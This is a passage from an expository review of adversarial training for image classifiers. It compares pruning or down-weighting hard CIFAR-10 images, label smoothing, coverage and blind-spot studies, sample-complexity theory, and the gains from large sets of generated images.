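In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (ICCV 2025), two members of the same team had already questioned the focus on hard samples. They found that adversarial examples which still fool a trained network are, in one sense, learned better than those it resists, because the attack changes the network's response to them less. For example, an attack might move one image from 52% "cat" to 48% and another from 95% to 70%. The first may now be misclassified even though the network's response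 to it changed much less. They concluded that adversarial training degrades the boundary by fitting hard adversarial examples too thoroughly. Their remedy, RPAT, encourages the network's response to change smoothly as the attack grows. In the comparison in *Robust Alignment*, RPAT scored 50.75% under AutoAttack and ReBAT 50.72%, so the diagnosis has yet to bring much extra robustness. The two papers also aren't independent evidence, because they share two researchers.

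### Removing the hardest images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, researchers in Seoul took the more direct approach of removing training images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified its unaltered version during training. They then trained a wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) on different subsets of CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of about 8/255, and tested it with Adaptive Auto Attack, which is meant to be as reliable as AutoAttack but faster.

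| Training images | Unaltered test images correct | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| All except the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| All except the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The network trained only on hard images did worse under attack than random guessing, which would score 10%. But with ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 images were nearly as useful as the easiest 10,000, giving 77.6% accuracy on unaltered test images compared with 78.5%. A large gap appeared only with adversarial training, and it grew with the budget. At 2/255, the hard images gave 22.5% robust accuracy and the easy ones 62.0%. At 4/255, the figures were 9.0% and 51.5%.

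Dropping the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. In the TRADES sweep described earlier, raising the weight on the boundary term from 1 to 5 gave a better tradeoff, adding 5.9 points of robust accuracy and losing 5.3 points of clean accuracy, though with a different network and attack. When the Seoul team dropped only the hardest 10%, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.8 points and clean accuracy fell by about the same amount. Robust accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100 (from 27.4% to 28.1%) and SVHN (from 35.2% to 40.9%), but not on STL-10, a smaller collection of larger photographs. Under plain PGD, the CIFAR-10 network trained without the hardest 10% looked slightly less robust than before. This is the opposite of what happened with GAIRAT, whose gains appeared under PGD and disappeared under stronger attacks.

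Perhaps the most striking evidence comes from scrambled labels. The team gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images and trained on the full set. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 46.1% with the correct labels and 48.8% without those images. So the correct labels on the hardest tenth of the training set were worth only 0.4 points of robustness, although they were worth 4.5 points of clean accuracy. (All three robustness figures are lower than in the table because they come from the last epoch, after robust overfitting.)

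The team thinks that the network memorises these images. When the hardest 5,000 were in the training set, its robust accuracy on them reached up to 100%. When they were left out, its robust accuracy on them was 0%, though it still did well on easy images that were left out. The 0% is partly expected, because the team had picked images that networks keep getting wrong. The timing is more convincing, because robust overfitting began just as the network started to fit its hardest images. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on test images, while accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed.

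### What memorisation does in theory

The Seoul team uses a linear classifier and two kinds of samples, both labelled +1 or −1, to explain how memorising could reduce robustness. A normal sample has one strong feature, whose average is η times the label, and many weak ones, whose average is βη times the label. An attacker can shift every feature by ε, and the team assumes that βη < ε < η. Suppose η is 2, β is 0.25 and ε is 1. For a sample labelled +1, an attack lowers the strong feature's average from 2 to 1, which still has the correct sign. It lowers a weak feature's average from 0.5 to −0.5, which has the wrong sign. The classifier therefore learns to ignore the weak features during adversarial training.

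A hard sample has no strong feature. Instead it has a memorisation feature, something peculiar to the training images that happens to go with their labels. In training, this feature has an average of 2 and looks just as reliable as the strong one. On new hard samples its average is only 0.5, so an attacker can reverse it. Normal samples don't have this feature at all. With *m* normal and *n* hard samples, adversarial training gives the two features these weights:

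$$w_{\text{strong}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{memory}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard samples, the weights are 0.97 on a feature that works on new data and 0.24 on one that fails under attack. Every hard sample moves some weight from the first feature to the second. Adding hard samples provably lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test samples. It raises clean accuracy on hard samples, which would explain why removing the hardest CIFAR-10 images lowered clean accuracy.

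For normal samples, however, the proof of harm also requires the classifier to add a non-zero fixed bias to its score. Reducing the weight on the strong feature then makes the score smaller relative to the bias, which causes more errors. If the bias is zero, as one would expect with two equally common and symmetrical classes, shrinking the score doesn't change its sign, so the number of hard samples has no effect on normal ones. Even with a bias of 0.5 and the numbers above, the 10,000 hard samples lower robust accuracy on normal samples by less than 0.2 points. The model gives a good explanation of why hard images might add nothing to robustness, but a weaker one of why they should make a network worse on normal images.

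On CIFAR-10, pruning the hardest images helped until the team had removed about 20% of the dataset, and then performance began to decline. A refinement of the model helps explain why. Real images don't divide neatly into normal and hard, so the team lets the strength of the strong feature, α, vary between 0 and 1 from image to image. An image counts as hard if αη ≤ ε, because an attacker can then cancel the feature. With η = 2 and ε = 1, every image with α up to 0.5 is hard. Pruning in order of difficulty starts with images from which a classifier can learn nothing robust, then removes useful ones once it passes this threshold.

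The threshold depends on the budget. If ε falls to 0.25, only images with α up to 0.125 count as hard, so there is less to gain from pruning. The team's results fit this. The gain shrank at smaller budgets, and at 2/255 removing the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy from 83.0% to 82.7%. The 20% figure also depends on when the team removed images. They trained on the full set for 90 epochs and removed images only for the last 20, so the figure measures how many images a nearly finished network can do without, which could be more than it could do without from the start.

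### Softening the labels

Since the right cut-off depends on the dataset and the budget, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proposes keeping every image and asking for less certainty on the hard ones. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with something lower and spreads the rest over the other classes. The team's version, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), sets the target for each image according to its difficulty:

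$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

Here *s* is the image's difficulty, rescaled from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target probability of the correct class for the hardest image. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used λ = 0.5. The easiest cat keeps a target of 100% "cat", a cat of halfway difficulty has 75%, and the hardest has 50%, with about 5.6% for each of the nine other classes. The network no longer has to memorise the hardest images with complete certainty to reduce its loss.

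DPLS raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.1%. Removing the hardest 10% of images gave 52.6% robust and 86.4% clean accuracy. Smoothing every label equally, by about the average amount DPLS uses, gave only 52.0% robust accuracy, so it matters which labels the method softens. Giving hard images less weight without changing their labels gave 53.2% robust and 86.1% clean accuracy. This weighting is roughly the opposite of GAIRAT's, and it helped under a strong attack.

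Label smoothing can obfuscate gradients, as GAIRAT's weighting seems to, and the team acknowledges that something like this probably happened on SVHN. DPLS raised accuracy there from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under Adaptive Auto Attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 1.0 point instead of 2.2 under RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels. The gain was also smaller, about half a point, when they added DPLS to AWP, which had already reached 55.5% by also perturbing the network's weights during training.

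### Easy, random and hard subsets

The link between hard images and overfitting goes back to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack over the whole of training, then took the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 random images, with 1,000 per class in each set. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD for 200 epochs didn't overfit on the easiest images and overfitted as usual on the random ones. Training on the hardest images failed, with even worse overfitting, but the same images gave reasonable test accuracy with ordinary training or one-step attacks.

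The easiest images in each class also looked very similar to one another, while the hardest were much more varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled. We therefore can't tell whether the subset of hard images failed because of its difficulty, its variety, or its ambiguous and mislabelled images.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on the full set and tracked ten groups of images sorted by difficulty. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while the error on attacked test images rose. The Seoul team later found the same sequence with a larger network and another measure of difficulty.

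Their theory is interesting because it starts from the same fact as the case for boundary samples. They prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier on separable data converges to the same widest-margin solution as a support vector machine. The samples with the smallest margins also have the highest loss here, so the hardest samples determine the boundary. Liu and colleagues then suppose that the data come from several clusters. Each cluster has two classes whose separation is proportional to *r*, and a small *r* makes it hard. If the classifier trains only on cluster *l* and then faces attacked samples from all clusters, its error is

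$$\mathcal{R}(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_{k} p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

where *p* is the share of samples in each cluster and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*, so it falls as *z* rises. The function *g* grows with *r*, so a classifier trained on a well-separated cluster makes fewer errors on every cluster, including the hard ones. The disadvantage of training on a hard cluster increases with the budget. Having the most influence on the boundary is thus no guarantee of putting it in a good place. When two classes overlap, the samples with the smallest margins are also the noisiest guide to where the boundary belongs. But the theorem compares training on one cluster with training on another, and doesn't cover adding hard samples to easy ones.

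A network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. For deep networks at a perturbation size of 8/255, the estimated upper bound on this constant was about 39 times higher after training on the hardest images than on the easiest. A high bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the true constant may be much lower, but the difference fits the other results.

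Liu and colleagues still saw some value in hard images, because the network kept benefiting from more data as they added images from easiest to hardest, as long as they stopped training early. They also tried weighting each image in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the correct class under attack, so that hard images count for less. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.5% to 46.2% in a fast form of adversarial training. But when the Seoul team used Liu and colleagues' code to try the same weighting in standard adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 25.9% and robust accuracy from 51.8% to 21.9%. One possible reason is that training can do little to correct the network's errors when the images it gets wrong have almost no weight. A blanket rule to play down hard images can therefore do much more damage than a rule to favour them.

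### Building a small training set from easy images

If easy images do most of the work, a small training set should perhaps consist of them. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, apply this idea to coresets, which are small subsets chosen to stand in for the whole training set. They measure hardness by the average input gradient norm (AIGN):

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\nabla_x^{\,i}\,\ell(x,y)\big\rVert_2$$

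EasyCore scores each image by how sharply the loss responds to small changes in its pixels, averaged over the *N* epochs of training. This gradient becomes small soon after training begins if the image is easy, but stays large for much longer if it is hard. To compute the scores, EasyCore trains one network and saves it after every epoch. It then keeps the images with the lowest scores, for example the lowest 60%, as a coreset. The ranking seems to be similar across architectures, so the same coreset can be used to train other networks.

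Ramesh and colleagues report that EasyCore gives up to 7 percentage points more robust accuracy than other coreset methods with ordinary training, and up to 5 with TRADES. Those other methods were designed for clean accuracy; some choose samples spread across the data, and others choose uncertain samples. EasyCore may therefore be the better choice for someone who has to discard data and wants robustness, but this doesn't show that the discarded images were harmful.

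They also argue that easy images lie further from the decision boundary. Their evidence includes a two-dimensional map of the network's second-to-last layer, where the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images form the core of each class and the 10,000 hardest mix with other classes at the edges. After adversarial training, the separation is much less clear. They also trained a network on 1,200 points in a plane, and again on only the easiest 720. The boundary was smoother with the easy points alone because the network no longer had to bend it around the others. Whether the smoother boundary is correct depends on whether the missing points were noise or a rare but genuine part of a class.

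### From hard images back to boundary samples

Some evidence suggests that conclusions about hard images also apply to boundary samples. Ramesh and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks with a budget of 8/2550, which equals the 0.8/255 that *Robust Alignment* uses to identify boundary samples. Robust accuracy on the training images fell steadily as AIGN rose, so the networks were more likely to misclassify harder images at this tiny budget, although these errors include images that the networks got wrong before any attack.

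In a separate toy model, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* defines a hard sample as one closer to the boundary. Suppose that one correctly classified sample is 1 unit from the boundary and another is 5 units away, and that the attack moves both 2 units towards it. A sample's influence on the classifier is roughly the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. This rises from 0.27 to 0.73 for the near sample and from 0.007 to 0.05 for the far one. Attacks thus increase the influence of samples near the boundary much more than that of distant ones. Supporters of boundary weighting would accept this reasoning but see it as grounds for valuing those samples.

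But the two main experiments were about different images. *Robust Alignment* counts an image as a boundary sample only if the network classifies it correctly, while the pruning experiments remove hard images, the ones the network misclassifies most often. An image can't be a boundary sample while the network misclassifies it. Memorisation may bring many hard images close to the boundary, but only late in training. The evidence that the hardest images add no robustness at 8/255 is fairly good, because it comes from two teams that used different networks and different measures of difficulty. The evidence about correctly classified images near the boundary is much thinner and rests mainly on one set of curves.

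Someone who favours boundary samples can therefore accept most of these results. They can hold that training should concentrate on images that the network classifies correctly but an attack can flip, and should drop images the network keeps getting wrong or reduce their influence. DPLS supports reducing their influence, since keeping hard images with less certain labels worked better than removing them. So does an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which giving no weight to images below a threshold margin lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost five points, though pruning a limited number of extreme cases does help.

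The pruning gain may also have less to do with difficulty than it seems. The hardest CIFAR-10 images come disproportionately from a few classes, mainly animals, so removing them also changes the mix of classes. When the Seoul team removed the hardest 10% of images regardless of class, TRADES improved from 54.1% to 54.6%. When they removed the hardest 10% from each class, it improved to only 54.2%.

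This defence means giving up GAIRAT and MAIL as published, because both favour the misclassified images that the pruning experiments suggest a network can do without. It also still has to account for the finding that a weaker attack on correctly classified boundary samples did no harm. A more direct test would remove those samples and, in a separate run, remove the same number of random images from the rest of the training set. Neither *Robust Alignment* nor the pruning study included this comparison. If removing the boundary samples reduced robustness more, at least some of the extra attention to them would be justified. If both runs lost the same amount of robustness, being near the boundary would give an image no special value.

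## The case for covering the data distribution first

Reweighting and pruning only change the influence of images already in the training set. In regions of the data distribution with no training images, they have nothing to act on, and the boundary's position depends on how the network happens to generalise. Researchers who want training to cover the distribution first argue that a network is robust only near its training data, so it is vulnerable wherever that data has gaps. In an article by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the machine-learning researcher Brian Bartoldson gives the example of a classifier that has a good sense of what a horse looks like but hasn't seen every variation, which leaves it open to attack.

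*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 57 papers on how training data affect robustness, found some support for this. Adversarial examples were common in regions with few samples, and classes whose samples lay close together tended to be more robust. But most of the experiments used only images, and most of the theory assumed very simple data distributions.

### Blind spots

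Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how far each test image lies from the training set. Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to how similar two photographs are, so they compared images in a network's latent space:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert h(x)-h(x_{(i)})\big\rVert_2$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of a test image, and the *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the *k* training images with the closest representations. The experiments used *k* = 5, but larger values gave similar results. It also made little difference whether the representations came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

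They then attacked the test images that PGD-trained networks classified correctly. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often the further an image was from the training set. This fits both the coverage view and the boundary view. A photograph that looks half like a cat and half like a dog falls between two clusters in latent space, so it is far from most training images and close to the decision boundary. They didn't measure distance to the boundary, so their results don't show which of the two made the images vulnerable.

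A comparison across the three datasets is even weaker evidence. Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of images for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10, and the estimated mismatch between training and test data rose in the same order. But the attack budget for Fashion-MNIST was only a third of that for MNIST, which could explain why its network looked stronger. Coverage was also slightly worse for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST when measured instead by average distance to the nearest training images.

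The more striking experiment used new images that people would still accept as valid. Huan Zhang and colleagues changed every pixel of a test image by the same rule:

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta$$

With pixel values from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), α reduces the contrast and β brightens the image. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, for example, the black background of a handwritten digit turns 30% grey and the strokes stay white. The digit is easy to read, and the network still classified 98.1% of these images correctly. The attack then started from the changed images, with its budget reduced from 0.3 to 0.21 in proportion to their lower contrast.

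The network's robust accuracy was about 89% on the original MNIST images and less than 0.1% on the grey-background images. On Fashion-MNIST, a milder change (α = 0.9, β = 0.05) cut robust accuracy from about 81% to 38%. The reported results are very similar for two other defences, which mathematically guarantee robustness on the training images.

Huan Zhang and colleagues call these images blind spots and place them in regions where training data are sparse. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. In the table below, shades range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the fourth column is the background shade plus the attack's budget.

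| α, β | Background shade | Budget | Lightest shade the attack can give the background | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (original) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.7, 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

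During training, the attack could lighten a black background to 0.30 at most. The defence held up to that shade and had mostly collapsed by 0.36. The results with the full budget of 0.3 fit the same order, and those for Fashion-MNIST nearly do. The network was therefore robust to almost exactly the changes it was trained on, as the coverage view predicts. But the gap in coverage was a range of grey shades and had little to do with sparse regions of latent space. By the study's own distance measure, changed images were barely further from the training set than the originals, even at settings where most attacks succeeded.

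Training on digits with grey backgrounds would probably close this gap. Huan Zhang and colleagues accept that augmentation can remove some blind spots, but argue that nobody could list them all for images as varied as photographs. They didn't test the contrast change on CIFAR-10. They say about half of its test images are already in blind spots, which seems to mean only that attacks on those images work.

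In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern with a very different attack. They trained three networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new mask colours.

### How many samples robustness takes

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors proved that robust learning can need far more samples than ordinary learning even on very simple data. Their model has two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points around its own centre.

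A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner estimates the centre of a class and scores new inputs by how well they match it. An estimate from a single sample is so noisy that about 42% of its features have the wrong sign. On unaltered inputs these errors mostly cancel out over the 10,000 features, and the classifier gets more than 99.9% right. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.5 will move each one in the direction that lowers the score for the correct class, so the errors add up and the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. With ten samples, the estimate is accurate enough for the classifier to get about 99% of attacked inputs right.

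Robustness requires more samples than ordinary accuracy, and the difference grows with the number of features. With 16 times as many features and twice the noise, one sample is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness requires about 30.

This argument supports collecting more data, but it supports coverage only indirectly. Every sample comes from the same two clouds, so no part of the distribution is missing from the training set the way grey backgrounds were. The size of the effect also depends on the distribution. According to Xiong and colleagues, robustness requires more samples for Gaussian mixtures than for mixtures of Bernoulli distributions, whose features take only two values.

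*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) addresses coverage explicitly. It models each class as a low-dimensional surface in the high-dimensional space of possible images. A robust classifier must be correct at every point within ε of these surfaces, and the paper examines how densely the training samples must lie on them.

Let *R* be the distance from the surfaces to the ideal boundary, which runs midway between the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that adversarial training guarantees the correct label within *R* of each training sample and nothing beyond that. If every point on a surface has a sample within δ, training is certain to succeed when

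$$\delta \le R-\varepsilon$$

An attacked input is at most ε from a point on the surface, and that point is at most δ from a sample, so the input is at most ε + δ from a sample. If this distance must not exceed *R* = 1, an attack budget of ε = 0.5 requires a sample within 0.5 of every point on the surface, and a budget of 0.75 requires one within 0.25. On a surface with *k* dimensions, halving the distance takes about 2^k times as many samples, or roughly a thousand times as many when *k* is 10.

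A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training sample, can use samples twice as far apart as adversarial training can. The paper proves that, for two flat parallel surfaces, adversarial training needs more samples than this classifier by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore replace the fixed budget with the sample's Voronoi cell, the region closer to that sample than to any other. The cells are large where samples are sparse, so the attack searches the gaps between samples. The two researchers reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time and competitive results on CIFAR-10, but their method has no entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

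The theorem is too pessimistic about real networks because it assumes that training guarantees nothing beyond a fixed distance from each training example. Test photographs are rarely near-copies of training photographs, yet the network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified almost half of them correctly under attack. The theorem gives the amount of data needed to guarantee robustness, but a network that generalises well may need much less.

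### The boundary term that remains

A newer result includes both the amount of data and the boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a two-class classifier *f* with the best possible classifier for unaltered inputs. They call the difference in error rates excess risk, and prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\mathcal{E}_0(f)+B_r(f)\big\}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_r(f)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_0(f)+B_r(f)$$

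Here ℰ₀ is the excess risk without an attack, ℰᵣ is the excess risk when an attacker can move inputs by up to *r*, and *B*ᵣ is the probability that an input lies within *r* of the classifier's decision boundary. If ℰ₀ is 4% and *B*ᵣ is 20%, ℰᵣ is between 12% and 24%. This resembles the split behind TRADES, but *B*ᵣ also counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so it depends only on where the inputs and the boundary are, not on the labels.

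The proof treats each input separately. If the decision boundary is out of the attacker's reach, the attack doesn't affect the error on that input. If it is within reach, the attacker can always cause an error. Even the best classifier can err up to half the time when the label is uncertain, so an input within reach of the boundary adds between a half and 1 to the excess error.

Zhang, Peng and Yang then ask how small the adversarial excess can get with *n* training samples on the hardest distributions their assumptions allow. Apart from constant factors, the answer is

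$$n^{-\frac{\bar\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\bar\beta+d}}+\psi(r)$$

The first term falls as the training set grows. It falls more slowly when inputs have more features (*d*), and faster when the class probabilities change smoothly (β̄) or few inputs are ambiguous (α). The second term depends on the attack and on the roughest direction in the data, and it remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly.

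If β̄ = 1, α = 0.5 and *r* = 0.01, and we ignore the constants, the second term is about 0.03. With one feature, the first term falls to the same size at 1,000 samples, after which more data help little. With ten features, reaching that size takes a trillion samples.

Supporters of coverage can point out that photographs have thousands of features. Even if photographs vary in far fewer ways, nobody is likely to collect enough of them for the first term to stop mattering. Supporters of boundary training can reply that the second term concerns only the boundary and will remain even with enough data.

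But in the theory, fitting boundary samples more closely can make a classifier less robust. Suppose a small pocket of dog photographs lies among the cats. A classifier can call everything in the pocket "cat" and get those dogs wrong, or it can draw a boundary around the pocket and expose every input nearby to attack. If the pocket is small compared with the reach of the attack, ignoring it causes fewer errors under attack. The best classifier in the theory therefore averages over wider areas as *r* grows, and loses some clean accuracy as a result. This agrees better with the pruning experiments than with GAIRAT's weighting.

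The theorem about sample size also assumes that inputs occur everywhere with at least some minimum density. This excludes the sparse regions that worry supporters of coverage, so the theorem doesn't show how much harm a gap in the data does. And the paper's experiments use few features. On a breast cancer dataset with three features, a classifier built on the theory misclassified 6.4% of test cases, averaged over attacks of different sizes, compared with 6.8% for a PGD-trained network.

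### What large datasets have achieved

The strongest argument for covering the data distribution first is that training on more data has improved robustness. RobustBench lists two versions of a large network, WRN-70-16, from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The version trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.1%, while the one trained with extra photographs from elsewhere has 65.9%. None of the weighting or pruning methods so far came close to a gain of almost nine points under a strong attack.

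The extra photographs don't need labels, since an ordinary classifier can predict them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used this method and reached 59.5% with a smaller network. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues added GAIRAT's weights to the same method and gained 0.1 points.

Later researchers generated the extra images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used EDM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. They trained networks with TRADES and varied the number of generated images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

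| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting lowered the network's accuracy by nine points without generated images and disappeared with 500,000 of them. Training for longer also helped when there were enough images. With 20 million images and larger batches, accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training time made the best checkpoint slightly worse. A bigger network trained on 50 million images reached 70.7%, compared with 66.6% for the best model at the time trained with extra real photographs.

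As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, while GAIRAT ranked 35th. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top model, a very large network (WRN-94-16), with 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Every model in the top ten used at least 20 million synthetic images. The best model listed without additional images had a robust accuracy of 58.09%, but it was also a smaller network, so not all of the 15.6-point difference comes from data.

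Progress has slowed, however. Going from 50 million images to 300 million and using a larger network added only three points, and nobody has passed the 2024 result on this leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, the top entry is still the 42.7% that Zekai Wang and colleagues reached in 2023. Any classifier's score is also limited, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy would level off at about 90% for this reason.

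Generated images also help with certified robustness, where a mathematical proof shows that no attack within the budget can succeed. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certifiably robust networks up to a billion parameters. As the models grew, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall. Adding generated images fixed the decline. Obfuscated gradients can't explain this improvement, because a proof doesn't depend on how good an attack is.

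### Diversity, number or quality

A larger set of generated images is usually also more varied. How realistic the images look matters too. The experiments by Zekai Wang and colleagues only partly separate the effects of quantity, variety and realism.

The experiment varied the number of generated images but kept the length of training fixed. In every epoch the network saw 50,000 images, of which at most 40,000 were generated, so it saw about 15 million generated images over 400 epochs. Each image appeared about 140 times when the pool held 100,000 images, and about 14 times when it held a million. When it held 50 million, most never appeared, which helps explain why the gains levelled off. Since the amount of training was the same, the benefit came from replacing repeated images with new ones. But new images add to both number and diversity, and the experiment had no pool of near-duplicates,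 which would have increased the number without the diversity.

Quality is easier to test. A diffusion model builds an image in a series of steps, and using fewer steps leaves it rougher. Training on a million images made in five steps gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%, lower than training on 100,000 normal ones. Ten steps gave 62.8% and 20 gave 63.4%, with almost no change after that. Better images can also make up for having far fewer of them. With a million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 matched the 63.4% that an earlier team had reached on the same architecture with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate image quality, because EDM made images for a requested class and the team kept only the fifth that another classifier scored highest.

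Zekai Wang and colleagues measured the quality of generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which also depends on how diverse the images are. It compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so a generator scores poorly if its images are blurred or if they are sharp but all alike. A better score could therefore mean more realistic images, more varied ones, or both.

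The nearest thing to a test of coverage used TinyImageNet, a subset of the much larger ImageNet collection. A network trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The network and the length of training were the same in both cases, so the generator's training data made a large difference. However, the images from the ImageNet-trained generator may also have been more realistic, and they made up a larger share of each batch. That generator may also have been trained on some of the test photographs, since TinyImageNet comes from ImageNet.

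Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by nine points even though the generator was trained on no new photographs. The generator could recombine what it had learned, but it had no information about kinds of cat missing from the training set. Much of the gain probably came from filling in the space between known images, which makes it harder for the network to memorise them individually.

Studies of ordinary networks also suggest that the choice of images can matter more than their number. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as masks, blurring and artistic styles. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by only 3.2 points on average. The most robust network, a version of DINOv2 trained on curated images, slightly outperformed networks trained on about 155 times as many images. But larger datasets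 tended to go with larger networks, which makes it hard to separate their effects, and these attacks are unlike the tiny changes that adversarial training usually deals with.

Supporters of boundary training can still argue that large datasets help partly because they contain more images near the boundary. If a million images drawn from the whole distribution include some near the boundary, 300 million include about 300 times as many. Zekai Wang and colleagues themselves think that their generated images help because some are hard to classify robustly. Their evidence is that accuracy on the training images fell as the pool grew, but it would also fall if the network had too many images to memorise. The results make a good case for getting more data rather than reweighting the same 50,000 photographs, but they don't show whether images near the boundary or far from it produced most of the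 improvement.

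## Does boundary weighting narrow what the model learns?

In the experiments with generated images, networks became more robust when new images replaced repeated ones. Boundary weighting could have the opposite effect, because the network learns mostly from the same small part of its training set. The other images stay in the set, but their weights are too small to have much influence on the result.

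It is well established that GAIRAT gives most images very little weight, and that the images it weights most heavily depend on the attack and the stage of training. Other claims, such as that boundary samples are near-duplicates or that weighting neglects whole subgroups, are so far supported only by argument.

### Fewer effective samples

Very uneven weights make a training set behave like a smaller one. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

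$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose the 100 samples nearest the boundary, out of 1,000, each have a weight of 10 and the other 900 each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,900, and their squares add up to 10,900. Dividing 1,900² by 10,900 gives about 331. If the samples are independent and equally variable, a weighted average over all 1,000 is about as noisy as a plain average over 331.

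GAIRAT's weights are far more uneven than this. In the earlier example of a batch with 28 cat-like images and 100 ship-like ones, the effective sample size is 28. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that about four-fifths of CIFAR-10's training images had weights below 0.2 in a GAIRAT network. If those weights are close to zero and the rest are about equal, the effective sample size of the 50,000 images is roughly 10,000.

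Boundary weighting has been shown to reduce the effective sample size, but this doesn't prove that the network learns less. Images that the network already classifies correctly under attack have a small loss and contribute little to the gradient even with equal weights, so reducing their weight probably affects learning less than the effective sample size formula suggests. The weights also change from epoch to epoch, and every image counts equally during the burn-in period.

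The formula also doesn't depend on which samples have the large weights. It gives 331 whether the hundred heavily weighted images come from all over the distribution or are all photographs of one cat.

### Near-duplicates from one stretch of boundary

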